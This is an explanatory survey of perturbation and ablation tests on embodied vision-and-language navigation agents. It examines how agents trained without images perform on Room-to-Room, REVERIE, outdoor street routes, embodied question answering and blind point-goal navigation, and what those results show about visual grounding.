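# Do embodied navigation agents use what they see? Perturbation tests and their interpretation

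## What does a navigation agent receive, and what would count as using vision?

An embodied navigation agent is a computer program that steers a body, most often a simulated robot, through a building or along a street. At each step, the program receives an observation from the body's sensors and picks a movement, which changes what the sensors observe next. In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), the agent also receives an instruction written by a person and has to reach the place it describes. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) treats such an agent as a policy, π(a_t | o_≤t, I), which assigns a probability to each possible action a_t, given every observation o so far and the instruction I.

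A navigation agent's observations include camera images, but the agent may reach its goal without using them. Researchers have had reason to suspect this since 2018, because some agents trained without images score as well as agents trained with them. How much this result matters depends on what other information those agents had and on what counts as "using" an image.

### One episode, step by step

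Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced Room-to-Room (R2R), the field's founding benchmark, in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*. They built it on Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, taken about 2.25 metres apart. They connected two camera positions wherever a robot could pass between them, dropped connections longer than 5 metres, and checked the result by hand. This gives each building a navigation graph, a fixed set of viewpoints and permitted moves. The average graph has 117 viewpoints, and the average viewpoint has about four neighbours.

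At the start of an episode, the simulator places the agent at a viewpoint, facing some direction, and gives it an instruction. One instruction begins "Head upstairs and walk past the piano through an archway directly in front". The agent must then turn right at the end of the hallway and wait by the moose antlers on the wall.

The agent next receives its view. The first R2R agent saw only what was in front of it and had to turn 30 degrees at a time. Most later agents follow *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Fried, Hu et al., 2018) and receive the whole panorama at once, as 36 views covering twelve headings at each of three camera tilts. They also receive a short list of directions in which they may move, which excludes any direction that leads into a wall or a table.

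The agent then scores each permitted direction using the instruction, the current view and a memory of the route so far, turns the scores into probabilities, and uses them to choose. The simulator replaces the old panorama with the one at the next viewpoint, metres away, without showing any views in between. This repeats until the agent chooses a "stop" action. The episode is a success if the agent stops less than 3 metres from the goal, measured along the graph.

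Stopping is part of the task, so an agent that walks through the goal and keeps going has failed. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) insist on this rule for navigation in general, arguing that an agent should not get credit for stumbling on its goal.

Each of the 7,189 R2R paths is the shortest route between its endpoints, with four to six moves over about 10 metres. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Learning for Embodied Visual Navigation Research* that the instructions therefore never describe complicated paths. An agent can also learn to expect short, direct paths without using any images.

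### Other tasks, and moving without a graph

*REVERIE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2019) keeps the Matterport3D graphs but replaces the route description with a household request about a distant object, such as "fold the towel in the bathroom with the fishing theme". Requests average 18 words, compared with 29 for R2R instructions, and the agent has to find its own way. At the end it must mark the object with a box or pick the right one from a set of candidate boxes, but it doesn't have to carry out the request. Researchers therefore score REVERIE agents on whether they stop within 3 metres of the object and whether they identify it.

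In embodied question answering (EQA), the agent starts somewhere in a synthetic house, receives a question such as what colour the bathtub is, and has to move to where it can see the answer. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) tested navigation and question answering separately. It measured navigation by the agent's remaining distance to its target in metres.

Two further tasks do not give the agent instructions in sentences. In object-goal navigation, the agent must find an object of a named category, such as a refrigerator. In point-goal navigation, it must reach a set of coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 3 metres west of where it began. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual point-goal set-up, in which the agent has a colour camera, a depth camera or both, plus a sensor that gives its position and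 heading. The agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees, or declare that it is done. To succeed, it must declare that it is done within 20 centimetres of the target and within 500 steps. From 2020, the organisers of the main point-goal competition removed the position sensor to make the task more like work on a real robot.

Point-goal agents move freely through a 3D model, while R2R and REVERIE agents jump between viewpoints on a graph, and this difference matters for any test of vision. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) lists three advantages that the graph gives the agent. The agent knows the layout of passable routes, even in a building it has never visited. It travels between viewpoints without error, and it always knows its exact position and heading. The paper calls the remaining task "visually-guided graph search".

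Their own benchmark, VLN in continuous environments (VLN-CE), moves R2R routes into a simulator where the agent can move freely. About 77% of the routes transferred successfully. The agent steps 25 centimetres forward or turns 15 degrees, so an average route takes about 55 actions instead of four to six, and it can get stuck on furniture. It receives colour and depth images but not its location or heading. The agent must now use its cameras to get much of the information that the graph had supplied.

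### The input channels

Anderson, Chang and colleagues asked in 2018 that every paper state all the sensory input its agent receives. This is especially useful when someone claims to have removed vision, because the camera image is one of many inputs. Many agents receive most of the inputs listed below, though none receives all of them.

| Channel | What the agent gets | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
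| Image features | Numbers that summarise what each view looks like | Colour camera, through a pretrained vision network |
| Depth | The distance to surfaces in view | Depth camera or the simulator's 3D model |
| Object features | Numbers that describe individual objects in the panorama | An object detector, or boxes from human annotators |
| Heading | The direction of each view or move, often relative to the agent | Simulator |
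| Permitted moves | The neighbouring viewpoints, or whether the way forward is free | Simulator |
| Previous action | The agent's last move; in some agents, a map of all viewpoints visited | The agent's own record |
| Position sensor | Coordinates of the agent, sometimes of its neighbours too | Simulator |
| Instruction | A route, a request, a question or a target | A person, or a program that fills in templates |

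The channels are often joined together, which makes it easy to miss how much information remains when one is removed. The agent of Fried and colleagues represents each permitted direction by an image feature joined to four numbers, sin ψ, cos ψ, sin θ and cos θ, where ψ is the heading and θ the upward or downward tilt. If the image feature is set to zero, the agent still has the four numbers, so it can match "turn left" to a direction on its left, and perhaps "go upstairs" to a direction that points up.

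Agents that build maps have more information left when their images are removed. DUET, the agent that Chen, Guhur and colleagues (2022) present in *Think Global, Act Local*, receives image and object features, along with the coordinates of its current viewpoint and the neighbouring ones. It uses the coordinates to build a map as it moves, recording when it last visited each place and how far apart the places are. All of this geometric information is available without images.

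Newer agents built on large vision-language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and images, still receive non-visual information like this. In the panoramic set-up of *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the model receives each candidate direction as an image with its relative heading and the distance to travel. The candidates are sorted from left to right, so even if every image were blanked out, their order alone would give the model some information about where "left" is.

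So an agent with "no vision" usually lacks only one of the inputs in the table. Thomason and colleagues, who are unusually explicit about this, write the agent's choice as a_t ← M(V_t, L, a_{t−1}; W), where V_t is the image, L the language, a_{t−1} the previous action and W the information about which moves are available. To remove vision, they replace V_t with a vector of zeros and leave the other inputs unchanged. Even their agent with the fewest inputs, which loses both image and language, keeps its previous action and W.

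Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing is Believing?*, likewise changed only the view features in their experiments with DUET and left the instruction, object features and position information unchanged. The object features are a particular concern because they describe what is in the room, so an agent without view features may still be able to tell that there is a sofa to its right. Depth raises a similar problem in VLN-CE, since a depth image without colour still shows walls and doorways. A "blind agent" is one trained and tested without image input, but it may still have a lot of information about the building.

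### How researchers score an agent

The success rate (SR) is the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal, typically within 3 metres in VLN (*From Instruction Following to Cognitive Navigation*, 2026, a survey preprint). SR depends only on where the agent stops, so an agent that ignores half the instruction and reaches the right room by another door still succeeds. This was a deliberate choice in R2R, because many of the instructions do not specify the path.

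Anderson, Chang and colleagues proposed a second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), which also accounts for how far the agent travels.

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · l_i / max(p_i, l_i)

Here N is the number of episodes, S_i is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, l_i is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and p_i is the length of the path the agent took. For example, suppose there are three episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 metres. In the first, the agent walks 10 metres and succeeds, which adds 1 to the SPL sum. In the second, it walks 20 metres and succeeds, which adds 10/20, or 0.5. In the third, it walks 8 metres and stops in the wrong room, which adds 0. SR is 2/3, about 67%, and SPL is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5. An agent can succeed by stopping slightly short of the goal, within the threshold, so its path may be shorter than l_i. The "max" in the formula prevents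 such an episode from adding more than 1.

SPL can never exceed SR, but one can change without the other. If a change to the images makes the agent explore less, SPL may rise even if the agent succeeds no more often. SPL also misses some inefficiency. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that SPL doesn't penalize pausing or turning on the spot, since neither lengthens the path. So if a corrupted image makes an agent pause or turn before moving on, its SPL can stay the same.

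### Training, and the buildings used for testing

An agent's score is hard to interpret without knowing whether it trained in the buildings where it was tested. R2R uses 61 of its 90 buildings for training and holds back 1,020 instructions from those same buildings as a "seen" validation set. Another 11 buildings, with 2,349 instructions, form the "unseen" validation set, and the last 18 form the test set, whose goal locations are secret. The split matters for vision because in a seen building, an agent can recognize a hallway by its painting and turn right because the training routes mostly went right from there. That association doesn't help in an unseen building, where images are useful only if the agent has visual knowledge that carries over from other buildings.

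Anderson, Wu and colleagues compared two ways of training an agent. Under teacher forcing, the agent predicts a move at each step, but the simulator carries out the correct move regardless, so the agent only sees viewpoints along the correct path. Under student forcing, the simulator carries out a move sampled from the agent's own predictions, and the training signal is the next step on the shortest path from wherever the agent has ended up. The agent sees more of the building and practices recovering from mistakes, but training takes longer.

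The choice of training regime can change how much an agent relies on each input. With teacher forcing, the previous action the agent receives in training is always correct, so it is a better clue than in testing, when the agent's previous action may be wrong. A comparison of agents with and without images may therefore come out differently under the two regimes. Thomason and colleagues report their R2R ablations under both.

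### Three meanings of "using" an image

Suppose a friend tells a visitor to turn left at the red postbox and stop at the bakery. Overnight someone paints the houses along the street, and the visitor slows down and crosses to the other pavement. Her behaviour is sensitive to what she sees, but this doesn't yet show that she uses the postbox to decide where to turn.

If she can no longer reach the bakery when blindfolded, she was relying on her sight. But she may have needed it only to avoid traffic, and turned left because she knew the turning was two hundred paces from the station. To find out whether the postbox guided her, we have to move it. If we move it one street further on and she turns there, following the directions as given, her walk was visually grounded.

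A navigation agent is sensitive to an image if its actions change when the image changes. It relies on the image if its score falls when the information in the image is removed. It has visual grounding if its actions follow the task-relevant content of the image and change correctly when that content changes.

Grounding requires sensitivity, at least to the content that matters, but other inferences between these properties need care. The visitor might steer by the postbox when she can see it and count her paces when she cannot. The blindfold then does not hinder her, even though she was using her eyes a minute earlier. Similarly, an agent whose score does not fall when its images are removed may have been using them while it had them, with another channel available to supply the same information. A fall in the score does not establish grounding either, because the agent may have needed the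 images for something as crude as telling a corridor from a bedroom.

### Retrained and test-time ablation

An ablation removes or replaces one input to find out what it contributes. Whether this happens before or after the agent is trained matters a great deal.

A retrained ablation removes an input during both training and testing. Thomason and colleagues, for example, trained the same architecture, with the same number of parameters, on the task with the image features replaced by zeros. The result shows what score an agent can reach without that input, so it mainly describes the benchmark and the remaining inputs. If the blind agent does well, a good score on that benchmark does not prove that an agent uses vision. A sighted agent with the same score may still use its images, because it was trained separately and may have learned a different way of reaching the goal.

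In a test-time ablation, the agent trains with normal images, and the experimenter removes or replaces them only afterwards. This shows how one trained agent reacts to the change. A black frame or a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the agent received in training, so its performance can collapse because the input is unfamiliar as well as because information is missing. Using a real photograph of another room avoids part of this problem, but gives the agent misleading information instead of none. An agent trained without vision, by contrast, has had the chance to learn to navigate without it.

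Some experiments fall in between. Zhang and colleagues started from a model pretrained on ordinary image features and introduced their altered views during fine-tuning, the later and shorter stage of training. Their agents had time to adapt to the altered views but had not trained on them from the start, so their scores are not clear evidence on either question.

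## How well do instruction-following agents score when trained without images?

Between 2018 and 2022, several groups trained instruction-following agents without images and compared them with agents trained with images. In R2R buildings not used in training, the agents without images often scored about as well as the others, and sometimes better. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these results are weak evidence about how current agents use images, but much better evidence about R2R itself.

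### Room-to-Room without images

Thomason and colleagues retrained the original R2R agent several times, each time replacing different inputs with zeros. Under teacher forcing, the agent given only the instruction and its previous action succeeded in 22.1% of episodes in unseen buildings. The full agent, which also received images, succeeded in 19.6%. An agent with images but no instruction reached 16.6%, and an agent with neither reached 17.1%. Adding the instruction to the agent that had only its previous action therefore raised success by five points, while adding images did not raise success with or without the instruction.

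Under student forcing the order reversed, with the full agent rising to 21.8% and the blind one falling to 13.9%. Thomason and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration and training helped the full agent connect images with the instructions. They don't explain why the agent with neither input fell from 17.1% to 3.2%. A plausible reason is that its past actions were now its own choices instead of steps along a correct route, so the right next move depended on where those choices had taken it, which it couldn't determine.

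When each agent gets the training that suits it best, the one without images scores 22.1% and the one with images scores 21.8%. With 2,349 test instructions, sampling error alone is about 0.8 points on each score, so the 0.3-point difference doesn't show that either agent is better.

Both of the tied agents are weak, though. A hand-written program that picks a random direction and makes up to five forward moves scores 16.3%, and the original R2R agent may have been too poor to use its images. *Are You Looking?* (Hu, Fried and colleagues, 2019) ran the same kind of test on two of the strongest agents of the time. These were Speaker-Follower, the panoramic agent of Fried and colleagues, and Self-Monitoring, which matches the instruction to the view in a more elaborate way. The test left out the extra training data and search procedures that had raised the published scores.

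Speaker-Follower's best score in unseen buildings was higher without images (35.2%, under teacher forcing) than with them (29.0%). Self-Monitoring scored about the same either way, at 39.7% and 40.5% under student forcing. *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhang, Tan and Bansal, 2020) then repeated the test on a modified Speaker-Follower agent, and this time images raised the score in unseen buildings too, by 6.5 points.

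| Agent and training | Seen, no images | Seen, images | Unseen, no images | Unseen, images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original R2R agent, teacher forcing | 23.0 | 27.1 | 22.1 | 19.6 | Thomason and colleagues |
| Original R2R agent, student forcing | 15.4 | 38.6 | 13.9 | 21.8 | Thomason and colleagues |
| Speaker-Follower, teacher forcing | 34.1 | 40.4 | 35.2 | 29.0 | Hu and colleagues |
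| Speaker-Follower, student forcing | 29.7 | 53.3 | 31.7 | 29.0 | Hu and colleagues |
| Self-Monitoring, teacher forcing | 34.3 | 44.0 | 32.2 | 32.8 | Hu and colleagues |
| Self-Monitoring, student forcing | 36.1 | 62.8 | 39.7 | 40.5 | Hu and colleagues |
| Modified Speaker-Follower, imitation learning | 38.5 | 56.1 | 41.0 | 47.5 | Zhang, Tan and Bansal |

*Success rate on R2R, in per cent. The agents without images kept the instruction and their other inputs.*

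In buildings seen during training, images raised all of these agents' scores, by 4 to 27 points. The sighted agents had therefore learned to use their images, but most of what they had learned did not help in new buildings. There, the effect of images ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 8, depending on the agent and its training.

Hu and colleagues may have underestimated how much images help. From the snapshots of the agent saved during training, they chose the one to test by its score in seen buildings. This favours a snapshot that has memorised a lot about those buildings, and only the sighted agent can memorise what the buildings look like.

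The sighted and blind agents also succeed on different episodes, even when their scores are equal. Hu and colleagues found that the sighted agent did no better on average but often succeeded on instructions where the blind one failed. They also found that combining the two gave a higher score than either alone.

### How an agent follows a route it cannot see

A blind agent on a navigation graph still receives the instruction and a short list of permitted moves, which together are often enough to determine where to go. Hu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to turn left at the couch. If the graph allows only one left turn, the agent doesn't need to find the couch. The agent can also follow an instruction to go straight for 5 metres and stop without seeing anything.

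An agent trained without images can sometimes follow an instruction such as "leave the bedroom, turn left, walk along the hall and stop by the bathroom door." If the starting viewpoint has only one permitted move, that move takes the agent into the hall. There it has two new options, one to its left and one to its right, and the word "left" is enough to choose between them. After that, one move continues straight on and the others turn off. The agent can't see the bathroom door, but R2R routes have four to six moves, so stopping after about five is a reasonable guess. Stopping one viewpoint away from the goal is often close enough to count as a success. The agent would have to guess its route if there were two ways to the left, or if the instruction said only to go to the piano.

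Even the order of moves is informative. Thomason and colleagues counted how often each action followed each other action in the R2R training routes and found a very uneven distribution. An agent can learn, for example, that a left turn almost never directly follows a right turn, and that routes go forward for a fairly regular number of steps. It also learns whether the way forward is free, so it can walk until something blocks it and then turn. The agent with neither image nor instruction had only these habits, yet under teacher forcing it still scored slightly higher than the hand-written program.

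If route geometry accounts for much of an agent's score, blind agents should score higher when they receive more geometric information. They did, although the agents also differ in other ways. The original R2R agent, which is told only whether it can go forward, scored at most 22.1% blind. The later agents, which are also told the heading of every permitted move, scored between 32% and 41% blind in unseen buildings.

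Blind agents do poorly when the text gives no route, as in THOR-Nav, a benchmark that Thomason and colleagues built from simulated kitchens. The agent starts at a random place and must approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave. The text mentions the object but gives no directions that the agent could match to the room's geometry. In unseen kitchens, blind agents with the text succeeded in 3.5% of episodes, against 18.1% for the full agent. The gap was wider in seen kitchens, at 4.0% against 77.7%.

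### Why images did not carry over to new buildings

Geometry explains why blind agents do well, but sighted agents have the same geometric information plus images, so it doesn't explain why adding images helped so little in unseen buildings. Zhang, Tan and Bansal looked for the cause by ruling out alternatives.

They first tested whether the agent did worse in unseen buildings because people described those buildings in words it had not met in training. They measured how closely each test instruction resembled the nearest training instructions. Instructions for seen and unseen buildings were about equally close to the training instructions, and when the agent was compared on equally close instructions, it still did better in seen buildings.

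Agents might also do worse in new buildings because they have memorised the navigation graph, or layout, of their training buildings. If so, a blind agent, which has little besides the layout to rely on, should also do worse in new buildings. The blind agent tested did slightly better there, scoring 41.0% against 38.5% in its training buildings, which left the images as the remaining explanation.

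An agent trained on only some floors of each training building did worse the further a test route was from places it had seen. It succeeded on 62.5% of routes that crossed its training routes, 47.8% of routes on the other floors of the same buildings, and 42.4% of routes in new buildings.

Zhang, Tan and Bansal blame the form in which the images reached the agent. Most R2R agents of the period received each view as 2,048 numbers from ResNet, a network pretrained to classify photographs. Those numbers encode a lot of detail about visual appearance, so the same kind of object can produce quite different numbers in two houses with different styles. Hu and colleagues give the example of an agent that, with so few training buildings, may learn to connect the word "staircase" with a few particular staircases and miss one that looks different. The word "left", by contrast, has the same geometric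 meaning in every building and in thousands of instructions. An agent that can learn from both appearance and geometry may therefore come to depend mostly on geometry.

To test this explanation, Zhang, Tan and Bansal replaced the 2,048 numbers with coarser descriptions of each view and retrained the same agent.

| What the agent received for each view | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.5 | 41.0 |
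| ResNet features (2,048 numbers) | 56.1 | 47.5 |
| Probabilities of 1,000 object labels | 47.1 | 48.2 |
| Areas covered by detected objects | 55.9 | 50.0 |
| Areas of 42 categories, predicted by a small network | 52.6 | 53.3 |
| Areas of the same 42 categories, from human labels | 55.6 | 56.2 |

*Success rate on R2R, in per cent, from Zhang, Tan and Bansal.*

The object labels closed the gap between seen and unseen buildings mainly by lowering the score in seen buildings. The 42 categories did better, and with predicted categories the agent scored 53.3% in unseen buildings, about 12 points more than without images.

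The small network predicts those categories from the same ResNet features that the ordinary agent receives, so it can't add any information about the view. The ordinary agent therefore already had the useful information, but it learned to use parts of it that didn't transfer to new buildings. The small network was also trained on labelled views from 51 of the buildings, and some of the improvement comes from those labels. Even so, vision improved R2R scores in new buildings once the agent had a usable description of what was in front of it.

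Hu and colleagues tried something similar, with mixed results. Adding the labels of detected objects to the ResNet features raised Speaker-Follower's score in unseen buildings from 29.0% to 39.8%, putting it ahead of its blind version. Self-Monitoring hardly changed, with a best score of 41.6% with objects, compared with 40.5% with ResNet features and 39.7% blind.

### City streets

Outdoor agents depended on the graph even more. Schumann and Riezler (2022), in *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas*, trained agents on a street graph of 29,641 panoramas in Manhattan. They used two sets of written instructions, Touchdown and map2seq, and drew a line across lower Manhattan to test the agents on streets not used in training. An episode succeeds if the agent stops at the goal or at a neighbouring point.

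Their agent has an input they call the junction type, which is the number of streets leading away from the agent's position. They retrained the agent ten times for each combination of inputs, varying the image input and whether the junction type was included.

| Image input | Touchdown | Touchdown, no junction type | map2seq | map2seq, no junction type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 2.8 | 30.5 | 5.5 |
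| Low-level ResNet features | 14.9 | 4.3 | 30.3 | 7.1 |
| High-level ResNet features | 8.8 | 4.0 | 24.6 | 11.0 |
| Areas of 25 categories | 11.0 | 5.5 | 31.1 | 12.1 |

*Share of routes completed in the unseen area, in per cent, averaged over ten training runs, from Schumann and Riezler.*

On map2seq, the blind agent completed 30.5% of routes and the agent with low-level image features completed 30.3%. Without the junction type, the blind agent completed only 5.5%. An agent whose input identifies intersections can follow "turn right at the second intersection" by counting, and these agents could not reliably recognise intersections from images. Images supplied some of the missing information, but far from all of it (bottom row of the table).

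Schumann and Riezler argue that giving the agent the junction type is fair, because the agent could get the same number by turning on the spot and counting the exits. They concede that the junction type exists only because the streets are represented as a graph, and that an agent moving freely would not have it.

Images did help on Touchdown, mainly with finding the starting direction. A Touchdown agent starts out facing a random direction, and the first part of the instruction tells it how to turn, often by referring to a visible object. Schumann and Riezler divided the task into finding the starting direction, choosing turns and stopping. They supplied the correct actions for two of these at a time and measured success on the third. With low-level image features, the agent found the starting direction in 84.1% of cases, against 60.5% without images. It chose turns better without images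 (57.9%) than with them (52.4%), and stopping was nearly the same, at 34.0% without and 35.2% with. In map2seq the agent starts out facing the right way, so it doesn't have to do the one part of the task where images clearly helped.

The stopping result is surprising because people usually describe the end of a route by what is there. But when Schumann and Riezler masked the object words in the Touchdown instructions during both training and testing, task completion hardly changed, so their agents were making little use of the landmarks.

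Training on both datasets together roughly doubled the number of instructions, but the blind agent still matched the sighted one on unseen map2seq routes (33.2% against 33.5%). The researchers concluded that the agents needed to see more places. *VLN-Video* (2024) later tried this by pretraining an agent on driving videos, and reports that it completed 2.5 percentage points more routes in the unseen test area. The gain is consistent with that conclusion, but it is small.

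### Answering questions without looking

In embodied question answering (EQA), the agent is supposed to go and look at something before it answers. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a model that never moves or receives an image. It picks an answer using the average of the numerical representations of the words in the question, and it got 50.3% of the test questions right. The best published agent that navigated and looked got 53.6% when it started 10 actions away from the object, 46.2% from 30 actions away and 44.3% from 50.

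Predictable answers to the questions explain most of this. A program wrote the questions from templates, and all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appear in the training set. Answering each test question with its most common answer in training is right 48.5% of the time. Always giving the most common answer in the whole dataset is right only 17.2% of the time, so the regularities are specific to each question. EQA excludes the questions with the most predictable answers, but many predictable ones remain. Half of the questions about the colour of a bathtub, for example, have the answer "grey".

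Anand and colleagues concluded that the agents of 2018 made poor use of their surroundings, and that moving around could even hurt their performance. Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, replied that agents should be scored on how much closer they get to the object as well as on their answers. The question-only model gets no closer. Their own agent, starting 50 actions away, ended 2.4 metres closer and answered 47.3% of questions correctly. They argue that its navigation makes its answers more credible.

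This is only partly convincing, because an agent can find the bathtub by sight and still answer "grey" because that answer was common in training. A navigation score doesn't show whether the agent used the image to answer. The navigation was also less impressive than it sounds. Thomason and colleagues found that having the question didn't help the agent get closer to the object when it started 30 actions away. An agent with images but no question ended 4.11 metres from the object on average, while the full agent ended 4.17 metres away.

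In a separate test of question answering, the model was given the views from a perfect route and answered 64.0% of questions correctly on an expanded version of EQA. The same model scored 48.8% when retrained with only the question and 44.2% with only the images, while always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%. Images therefore added about 15 points in this setting. They can help even without the question, because a room with one striking colour considerably narrows down the likely answers.

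A dataset can prevent this kind of guessing. Questions in IQUAD V1 are about whether an object is present in a kitchen, how many there are, or whether one thing is inside another, and the kitchens are randomised so that the same question has different answers in different scenes. Thomason and colleagues found that a model with only the question scored 41.7% in unseen kitchens, the same as giving the most common answer for each type of question. A model with only the scene scored 43.5%, and the full model scored 88.3%. The scene was provided as a complete map of object locations, so the result shows that the questions require information about the scene, but not that any agent could gather it with a camera.

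More recent benchmarks have checked for the same problem. *Lost on Campus* (2026) tests Qwen3.5-27B, a current vision-language model, on its diagnostic questions with all images removed. The model then scores about as well as random guessing or always giving the most common answer, and it scores substantially higher with images. This is reassuring, but the test is easier to pass than the one from 2018. Anand and colleagues trained their model on 7,190 questions from the dataset they tested it on, so it learned that dataset's patterns, whereas a ready-made model tested without images has had no such training.

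Written descriptions are also a poor substitute for images in at least one newer agent. *General-Purpose Robotic Navigation via LVLM-Orchestrated Perception, Reasoning, and Acting* (2025) replaced its agent's images with captions and a diagram of where each object is. The agent could still reach specific locations, but it became much worse at answering questions.

### Ablations from 2025 and 2026

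*Think Hierarchically, Act Dynamically* (Yue, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct recent comparison for an instruction-following agent. Its agent, MFRA, combines features of the view, the instruction and the agent's history. In unseen buildings, MFRA succeeds in 50.4% of episodes. Its success rate falls by 9.2 points to 41.3% without visual features, and by 14.4 points to 36.1% without the instruction. The caption gives the dataset as R2R, but the text gives it as REVERIE. REVERIE must be correct, because the scores include object identification, which R2R does not have.

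There are good reasons to doubt the apparent result that this agent needs its images and needs its instruction more. Yue and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the agent for each condition, so 41.3% could be what MFRA can learn to achieve without images, or what an MFRA trained with images scores when they are removed. They also report different scores for two conditions that ought to be identical, 36.1% for the agent "without language" and 43.4% for the agent with "visual + history only". If the second figure is right, removing the instruction lowers the score by 7.1 points, which is less than removing vision does.

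The score without vision is also suspiciously high. A REVERIE request gives no route, so a blind agent has very little information to guide it. Yet it scored 41.3%, well above some sighted agents in the same paper, such as VLNBERT at 30.7%. The blind agent may have kept its object features, which would provide a good deal of information about each room, but the paper does not specify this either.

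*NavOne* (2026) is clearer about training. Its agent, which plans a whole route at once on a top-down map, was retrained with one layer of the map at a time. With only the colour image, success was 36% in seen buildings and 20% in unseen ones. With only a layer that labels rooms and objects, success was 53% in seen buildings and 43% in unseen ones. As in earlier work, category labels transferred to new buildings better than raw appearance.

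There is no result for an agent given only the free-space layer of the map. The stated reason is that such an agent could not match a phrase like "turn left at the kitchen" to a place on the map. However, some of the 2019 R2R agents reached the goal 40% of the time without images. Planning on a top-down map may well be different, but testing an agent with only the free-space layer would have shown whether it is.

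Other recent ablations remove only part of the agent's vision. *VLingNav* (2026) varies what an object-finding agent can remember but doesn't change its current view. Success is 50.1% with full memory, 45.2% with only visual memory, 18.8% with only written notes and 15.4% with no memory. *LG-VLN* (2026) removes one of the two signals its agent uses to judge which parts of a scene are relevant to the instruction, and success falls to 12.0%. That agent uses ready-made models and has no navigation training, so there is no blind version to train. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) trains agents without images, but it tells them the distance and direction of the goal.

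Current agents built on vision-language models score much higher than any blind agent described above. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied four of them, three of which succeed in about 65% of episodes in the continuous version of R2R, where there is no graph to help. The best blind score in the table of R2R results is 41.0%, with a graph. Images probably account for some of that difference. But the blind agents were small models from 2018 to 2020, and a large language model may get more out of a route description than they could, even without images. Makowski and colleagues altered the inputs of already trained agents and found that their actions were sensitive to the images, the instruction and the memory of earlier views. They didn't test how well the same models would navigate after blind training.

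## Which navigation tasks can be done blind?

Given an instruction and a navigation graph, the best blind agents completed about 40% of Room-to-Room episodes in new buildings. In point-goal navigation, a blind agent has neither, but it can reach its goal 95% of the time because it knows the goal's coordinates and its own position. Blind agents mostly fail when they lose the position sensor or when they must find an object instead of a point.

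### Reaching a point without a camera

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained point-goal agents with no camera, touch sensor or microphone. At each step, the agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all measured from where it started, along with its previous action. It also receives its distance to the goal, capped at half a metre, because the agents did not learn to stop reliably without it. A recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, then chooses whether to move forward, turn or stop.

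The agents trained by reinforcement learning in 483 scanned scenes for about 2 billion steps, with rewards for getting closer to the goal and for stopping at it. The test covered 1,008 episodes in 18 new buildings, with routes of up to 30 metres and a limit of 2,000 steps per episode. In every episode the shortest path was at least 10% longer than a straight line, so the agent usually had to get around something.

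The blind agents succeeded in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.63. An earlier agent with a depth camera succeeded in 94.0%, with an SPL of 0.83. But the sighted agent trained on a different, larger collection of buildings, so a depth camera may still improve success despite the similar rates.

The test episodes came from *Habitat* (2019), the paper that introduced the simulator. Its blind agent succeeded only 35% of the time in Matterport3D buildings, after training for 75 million steps and with a limit of 500 steps per episode. Wijmans and colleagues gave their agents about 27 times as much training, four times as many steps per episode, and the extra signal near the goal. It isn't clear how much each change contributed, but a low blind score may only mean that the agent needed more training or more time.

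### Following walls

A blind agent has to discover walls by walking into them. It has no collision sensor, but if it tries to move 25 centimetres and its position hardly changes, it has probably hit something. To test whether the agent keeps track of collisions, Wijmans and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect them from the agent's memory. The classifier was right 98% of the time, and 96% of the time when given only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers.

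The agent spends most of each episode near a wall, which is surprising because its reward favours short paths and following walls is usually a detour. The researchers suspected that it does this because it doesn't know the building. To check, they trained other blind agents in one building each, with coordinates that stayed the same from episode to episode. These agents memorised nearly perfect shortest paths and did not follow walls, but they never succeeded in a new building.

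The general agent does more than follow walls, though. Wijmans and colleagues compared it with a "Bug" algorithm, a hand-written program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can get past. They even told the program whether to go left or right at each wall. It always reached the goal, but its SPL was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for the trained agent.

### What the blind agent remembers

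Wijmans and colleagues then limited how many past steps the agent could use. With only the current step, it almost never succeeded. Its performance improved with more memory up to about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

The agent had trained with unrestricted memory, so some of the loss under these limits may come from the unfamiliar condition. In *Habitat*, a hand-written program with no memory, which heads for the goal, succeeded in 12% of Matterport3D episodes, so a trained agent that scores close to zero without memory is doing worse than it has to. The researchers also trained new agents with limited memory from the start. These did better than the original agent under the same limits, but even the agent with 256 steps of memory, the most they could feasibly train, did not match the one with unrestricted memory.

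To find out what the memory contains, the researchers gave a second blind agent the memory that the first had when it reached its goal. The second agent started from the same place with the same goal and achieved an SPL of 0.85, compared with the first agent's 0.63.

Only about 13 points of that improvement come from the memory. A second agent scored that much lower when it started with an empty memory, or with one produced by an untrained network moved along the same path, than when it started with the real memory. About 3 of the other 9 points arise because the researchers left out the episodes that the first agent had failed, which had counted as zeros in the first agent's SPL.

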